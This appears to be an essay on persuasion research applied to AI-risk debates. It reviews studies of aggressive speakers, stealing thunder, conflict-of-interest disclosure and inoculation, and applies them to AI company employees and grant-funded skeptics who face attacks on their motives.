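Researchers have studied aggressive politicians far more than aggressive scientists. In a 2019 experiment, Lars König and Regina Jucks had people watch a scientific debate in which one speaker used either neutral or aggressive language. Viewers trusted the aggressive speaker less and found his information less credible. They also trusted the speaker less when the researchers introduced him as a lobbyist instead of a scientist, but they found his information equally credible.

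A warner who calls a skeptic an industry shill in a debate may therefore make her own evidence less convincing, even if the accusation is true. The experiment can't show how viewers who already agree with her would react, or whether they would forgive her if the skeptic had insulted her first.

A warner who attacks skeptics may also affect how people see other warners. Feinberg and Frimer note that a radical group can make moderate members of the same movement look better by comparison, which researchers call a radical flank effect. If a warner says that all skeptics are corrupt, a colleague who politely disagrees with the skeptics might seem more reasonable. But listeners who know little about AI safety may conclude that everyone in the field is hostile. Feinberg and Frimer say it is unclear whether incivility affects interest in a politician's whole party.

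### What the 2026 midterms don't show

Stan reports that most Republicans backed by the AI industry's super PACs lost in the November 2026 elections, and that the groups' biggest general-election bet, in South Carolina, failed. Public First, the super PACs' main rival, called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's efforts against regulation.

The election results don't show that voters punished the industry for attacking people who warn about AI, because Republicans lost almost everywhere. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that, on the morning after the election, Democrats seemed likely to end up with as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. He thinks AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Suppose Republicans lost three quarters of all close races. If a group had backed 12 Republicans in those races, we would expect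 nine to lose even if no voter had minded the group's advertisements.

To detect backlash, researchers would have to compare these candidates with similar Republicans whom the industry's groups didn't support. They would also have to separate attack ads from friendly ones, because ads praising a candidate can't cause a backlash against attacks. And they would have to separate attacks on people who warn about AI risk from attacks on other subjects.

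Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the AI industry lost. This doesn't prove that attacks always work, just as the industry's losses don't prove that attacks backfire. The groups probably chose opponents who were already vulnerable, or were helped by the national swing. They and their allies, who favored AI safety or populist opposition to the industry, also spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's side.

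The public's dislike of data centers doesn't settle whether attacks on AI researchers hurt the attacker, either. Gage reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers went against the industry, and that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That doesn't contradict Hashim, because people can care about data centers and still vote for their usual party. These voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills, and nobody asked them about insults to AI researchers. Sledge writes that AI super PACs faced a bipartisan "backlash" before the election, but the word refers to general opposition, which could exist even if the industry's allies had insulted no one.

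No published poll or experiment seems to have measured whether people think less of someone for attacking a warner or a skeptic. Researchers could show three groups of viewers part of an interview with Jacob Coxon, followed by no response, a polite question about his motives, or the claim that his resignation was a "media op". They would then ask what viewers thought of Coxon and the critic. They would need about 360 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in viewers' opinion of the critic as large as the average in Lau and colleagues' corrected results. They should also ask about the AI industry, since viewers who have never heard of the critic may blame the companies he seems to be defending.

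## Disclosing a weakness before an opponent does

The radio scientist could mention her donors before a critic does. Psychologists call this stealing thunder. *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle, 1993) defines it as revealing negative information about oneself, or about one's client in court, before somebody else does. In most experiments, people who did this fared better than people whose opponents revealed the same fact, but not clearly better than people whose secret never came out. The advantage can disappear if an opponent points out the tactic.

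Researchers have proposed several reasons why disclosing a weakness first works. A speaker who admits a weakness may seem more honest, which makes people readier to believe the rest of what she says. People may also decide that the weakness can't be very damaging, since they don't expect speakers to harm their own case. Or the weakness may have less effect when the opponent brings it up because people have already heard about it.

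### Mock trials

In their first experiment, Williams and colleagues had 257 students act as jurors and read or listen to an assault trial in which the defendant had earlier convictions for the same crime. Students were most inclined to think him guilty when the prosecutor brought up the convictions, and least inclined when nobody did. When the defense brought them up first, the result fell in between. But in that version the defense also argued that the convictions were irrelevant, and the judge repeated this to the jury, so the judge's remarks may account for part of the benefit of disclosing first.

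The second experiment, with 148 students, was a fairer test. A shipyard worker exposed to asbestos had died of lung cancer, and an expert testified, based on medical records, that the asbestos had caused it. In an earlier trial, the same expert had testified that such records could not show what caused a disease.

| Who brought up the earlier testimony | Students who found for the plaintiff |
|---|---|
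| Nobody | 58% |
| The opposing side | 43% |
| The expert himself | 65% |

The expert gave the same rather weak explanation whether he or the opposing side raised the matter, so only the timing differed. The 22-percentage-point gap equals about half a standard deviation. If the three groups were of similar size, its 95% range runs from about 3 to 41 points. The gap between 65% and 58% could easily be due to chance.

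Students also found the expert more credible when he raised the matter himself, but they were no more likely to think that asbestos had caused the cancer. That matters for the radio scientist, who wants people to believe her claim and not just think well of her.

In *Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited*, Dolnik, Case and Williams (2003) had mock jurors consider the case of a driver accused of killing another motorist. The driver had been drinking at a party. Jurors were less inclined to convict him when he simply admitted this than when the prosecution made him reveal it. If he added that he had felt able to drive, they found him more credible, but the effect on their verdicts was no longer reliable. The researchers thought the excuse might have sounded self-serving.

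A second experiment tested the explanations. Admitting the drinking helped even when the prosecution never mentioned it, so the benefit can't depend entirely on the prosecution repeating what jurors already know. Jurors who heard the defendant's own admission also considered the evidence weaker and less damaging, which is consistent with the admission changing what the evidence meant to them. However, they may have played it down afterward to justify their verdict.

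In another version, the prosecution told jurors that the defendant had admitted the drinking first to manipulate them. These jurors' verdicts did not differ reliably from those of jurors who first heard about the drinking from the prosecution.

Williams and colleagues found that credibility explained the effect, but Dolnik and colleagues found that it didn't. Kotowski (2004), in *Persuasion through the Revelation of Self-Incriminating Information*, points out that the two teams may have measured different things under that name. Kotowski expected an admission to help the speaker more if the speaker also rebutted the damaging fact, and if the audience didn't know that somebody else might reveal it. An experiment with 180 students supported neither prediction, though with only 30 students per group it could have missed a moderate effect.

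The effect may also depend on how closely people pay attention. In a later mock trial, some jurors listened to a fast, quiet recording while doing another task. Stealing thunder reduced guilty verdicts among these distracted jurors but not among those who could concentrate. Disclosing a weakness first may therefore help a warner more with people who skim her post than with a legislator's staff who read it closely.

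### Companies, politicians and doctors

Public relations researchers have tested the same tactic for companies in trouble. In 2005, Laura Arpan and David Roskos-Ewoldsen found that people considered a company more credible if it broke the news of its own crisis. *Is old news no news?* (Claeys, Cauberghe and Pandelaere, 2016) found that when a company did this, people paid less attention to later bad publicity, and that publicity did less harm to the company's reputation. Lost novelty may therefore help explain why the tactic works for companies, even if it explains little in a courtroom.

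Lee found in *Weathering the crisis* that disclosure did not make a crisis seem less severe, which counts against the idea that disclosing information changes its meaning. Disclosure worked better when people weren't aware that the company was trying to persuade them, which fits what happened when the prosecution exposed the driver's tactic.

These studies don't clearly show who responds best. Lee found a stronger effect among people attached to the brand. But *Softening the blow* (2013) reports that disclosure made no difference for companies with a good reputation, while it considerably reduced the damage for others.

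There seems to be no meta-analysis across research groups. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) comes closest. It pools six of the group's own experiments with 1,573 students, including some with weak results. The students read about a politician who had accepted a prohibited donation or a doctor who had failed to care for a patient properly. In some versions he revealed this himself, and in others somebody else did.

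In the main experiment, the politician's trustworthiness was rated 3.76 out of 9 on average when somebody else exposed him and 4.75 when he came forward. It rose to 5.63 when he also explained that he was coming forward because he didn't want to break the public's trust. Across all six experiments, a rough conversion from the test statistics suggests that coming forward raised trustworthiness ratings by about half a standard deviation and credibility ratings by about a third of one. Explaining why raised trustworthiness by about another quarter of a standard deviation but had no reliable effect on rated expertise.

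Every participant in these experiments learned of the misconduct, so the results don't show whether confessing is better than keeping quiet and never being found out. The politician and the doctor had done something wrong, whereas a scientist who takes a foundation's money usually hasn't.

### How disclosure can backfire

If the radio scientist brings up who pays her, listeners who had never thought about it will start to. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues pooled 61 papers in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* and found that telling people that content was sponsored lowered its credibility and increased resistance to it. This isn't a reason to hide a sponsor, because people who mistake an advertisement for independent advice trust it too much.

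Whether the scientist should disclose her donors first depends partly on how likely they are to come out anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60% of listeners would believe her if nobody mentioned the donors, 55% if she disclosed them, and 45% if a critic did. Disclosure then wins over more listeners, on average, if the chance of a critic mentioning them is above one in three. The chance is much higher than that for the head of an institute that lists its donors on its website. Even when the chance is low, listeners who have to take her word for something need to know about her interests.

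Disclosure can also affect what a speaker says. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, had people advise others on the value of a jar of coins, and paid some advisers more if the others guessed high. These advisers gave more biased advice when the others knew about the payment than when it was secret. The people they advised did not discount the advice enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off.

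In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers examined two reasons for this. Advisers may exaggerate to make up for the discount they expect. For example, a scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but expects listeners to halve her figure because of her donors, might say 20%. Listeners who don't halve it would come away with twice her real estimate. Advisers may also feel free to push their own interests once they have given fair warning.

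A scientist who warns the public has more reason to be careful than an adviser in a laboratory experiment, because colleagues can catch her exaggerating. But concern for her reputation may not be enough to keep her careful. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy also ran an experiment with coin jars, using advisers who had a reputation to protect, and they warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse.

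Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, penalties and social norms reduced the harm in some experiments. They doubt that these results carry over to medicine, because disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose. The scientist's bias, if she has one, is probably sincere and much harder to spot. As a precaution, she could settle on her estimate and have a skeptical colleague check it before she writes the disclosure, though nobody seems to have tested this.

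### Warning people about the attack, or answering it later

The scientist could also tell listeners what her critics will say and why those critics are wrong. Psychologists call this inoculation. It combines a warning of an attack with a rebuttal, so that people are both motivated and equipped to resist. Stealing thunder only reveals the fact about her donors, so to inoculate her listeners she would add something like, "People will tell you I say this for the money. I reached this conclusion years before I had any donors, and here is the paper."

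Inoculation has worked outside the laboratory. In a 1986 US Senate race in South Dakota, voters who had received inoculation messages were less swayed by attack advertisements, even ones on a subject the messages hadn't covered. The protection weakened over three weeks, so a scientist who inoculates her audience in a radio interview can't count on much protection when a hostile article appears months later.

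Researchers compared inoculation with later rebuttal during the 1988 presidential campaign and found that inoculation had only a modest advantage overall. Among people weakly attached to a party, it worked better than later rebuttal against attacks on a candidate's character, but worse against attacks on his positions. A motive attack is an attack on character, so the scientist might do best to discuss her donors in advance and answer objections about AI as they come up. One election is limited support for that advice, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The asbestos trial also supports discussing the donors in advance, though, because the expert's explanation helped more when he gave it before the attack.

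Warning an audience about an attack can also help the attacker. *Forewarned and forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), a meta-analysis, found that people who expected a persuasive message on a subject they cared about strengthened their own views and resisted it. On subjects that mattered less to them, people moved toward the message before hearing it, presumably so that they wouldn't feel gullible if it later persuaded them. Someone who rarely thinks about AI might likewise start to doubt the scientist merely because she says that critics will attack her.

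Inoculation can easily become source derogation too. If the scientist tells listeners that anyone who asks about her funding is working for the industry, she gives them a reason to dismiss a fair question before they hear it. She can avoid this by describing the accusation accurately and answering it without guessing at her critics' motives.

### Giving up the interest

People can also end a financial interest by leaving a job, giving up shares or turning down a grant. This is more convincing than disclosing the interest because it costs them money, and people who are only after money are less likely to do it.

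Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 employees of AI companies warn the public, and that half are sincere while half want money or attention. If 30% of the sincere employees and 3% of the others would give up their shares, 33 people do so, and 30 of them are sincere. Learning that an employee has given up shares should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the chance that he is sincere from 50% to 91%. Of the 167 who keep their shares, 70 are sincere, or 42%. Keeping the shares is only weak evidence of insincerity, because most sincere employees keep theirs too, with mortgages to pay and children to support. The 30 sincere employees who gave up their shares could still be wrong about AI.

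Lichtenberg reports that when Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely, he told the *New York Times* that he had once thought general AI was decades away and no longer did. He put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 to 20%. His departure answered the suspicion that Google was shaping what he said, but Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal and a former Google employee, complained that he had not supported colleagues who raised other concerns about AI while working at Google.

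Daniel Kokotajlo risked more money when he left OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. OpenAI later said it would not take them. Jacob Coxon lost shares by leaving Anthropic early, but critics still called his resignation a media operation.

These attacks don't show that the sacrifices were pointless, because they came from committed opponents. Undecided people may have been more impressed.

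Leaving an AI company can also create new financial interests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 amid disputes over safety and soon co-founded a company that aims to build safe superintelligence. Others write books or join institutes that depend on donors worried about AI. A former employee who wants to answer attacks on his motives should therefore disclose his current sources of income as well as what he gave up.

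An employee who resigns also loses access to the company's test results, so after a year or two their warnings may be based on outdated information.

### An employee who owns shares

Suppose an engineer at an AI company publishes a warning that its next system may evade human control. He owns company shares worth about $2 million and isn't ready to resign. He could open with a plain disclosure:

> "I work at the company I am writing about, and I own about $2 million of its shares."

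Or he could say more:

> "I work at the company I am writing about, and I own about $2 million of its shares. Strict regulation would probably make them worth less. But some people think that warnings like mine make our technology look impressive, and if they are right, I could gain. I am telling you this so you can decide how far to trust me. The test results are below, so you can check them yourself."

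Either version should leave people trusting him more than if a critic revealed the shares first. The difference may be smaller than in the experiments, because owning shares in one's employer is normal and many readers would assume he does. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people who confessed seemed more credible when they probably wouldn't have been caught.

The longer version should make him seem more trustworthy because it explains why he is disclosing the shares, but it probably won't make him seem more expert. He is also wise not to add that the shares don't affect his judgment, because readers might react to that claim much as jurors did to the driver's assurance that he had felt able to drive.

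But the longer version tells readers about a way the engineer could profit, which many would never have thought of. Readers of the plain version may assume that a shareholder wants to protect the share price, and conclude that he is speaking against his own interest. That could help him, because a 1978 experiment by Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found that speakers seemed more honest and persuasive when they took a position that their background or audience gave them reason not to take. The effect is likely to be small, since the Dutch psychiatrists gave a drug company no extra credit for bad news about its own drug. The longer version is more honest, but it probably works better than the plain one only for readers who already suspect hype, and worse for the rest.

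A critic could reply that the engineer mentions his shares only to win readers' trust. In the mock trial, a similar accusation eliminated the benefit of disclosure. In the longer version, the engineer openly says that the disclosure concerns trust. No experiment has tested whether this would make the accusation sound stale or make it easier to believe.

The test results are the best part of the longer version, provided he is allowed to publish them, because they depend less on his word.

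If he sold the shares first, critics could say he had cashed out before his warning lowered their price, and selling on inside information could be illegal. Giving the shares to a charity unconnected to AI would be harder to attack.

The experiments did not test several features of this case. The jurors heard one accusation from one prosecutor, while an AI employee may face hundreds from podcasts, politicians and anonymous accounts over several weeks. Most participants were students who had no stake in the verdict and had not already taken a side. The experiments also did not measure whether a warner's disclosure changes support for a law.

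### A skeptic with a company grant

Suppose a computer science professor writes that AI systems are nowhere near able to escape human control, and an AI company pays a third of his laboratory's budget. He could say: "An AI company pays for a third of my laboratory, and it would benefit if you believed me. It did not see this article before publication."

He should gain from disclosing the grant before a critic does, for the same reasons as the engineer. But he is arguing for what his funder would like people to believe, so he can't expect credit for speaking against his own interest. He could earn some by pointing to work of his that the company disliked, such as a paper that found a flaw in its product. Once he has disclosed the grant, he faces the same temptation to exaggerate as the engineer, and could likewise have someone who disagrees with him check the article first.

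If a researcher with a company grant expects people to call him a merchant of doubt, he can tell readers so and explain who chose his research questions and whether the company can block publication. He shouldn't call everyone who asks about the grant a doomer.

Turning down the next grant would be stronger evidence of the researcher's independence. But two of his students might lose their jobs if he did, so a critic can't infer much from his decision to accept it. A warner who treats that decision as evidence against him should consider whether she would draw the same conclusion about a scientist who keeps her donors because she has staff to pay.
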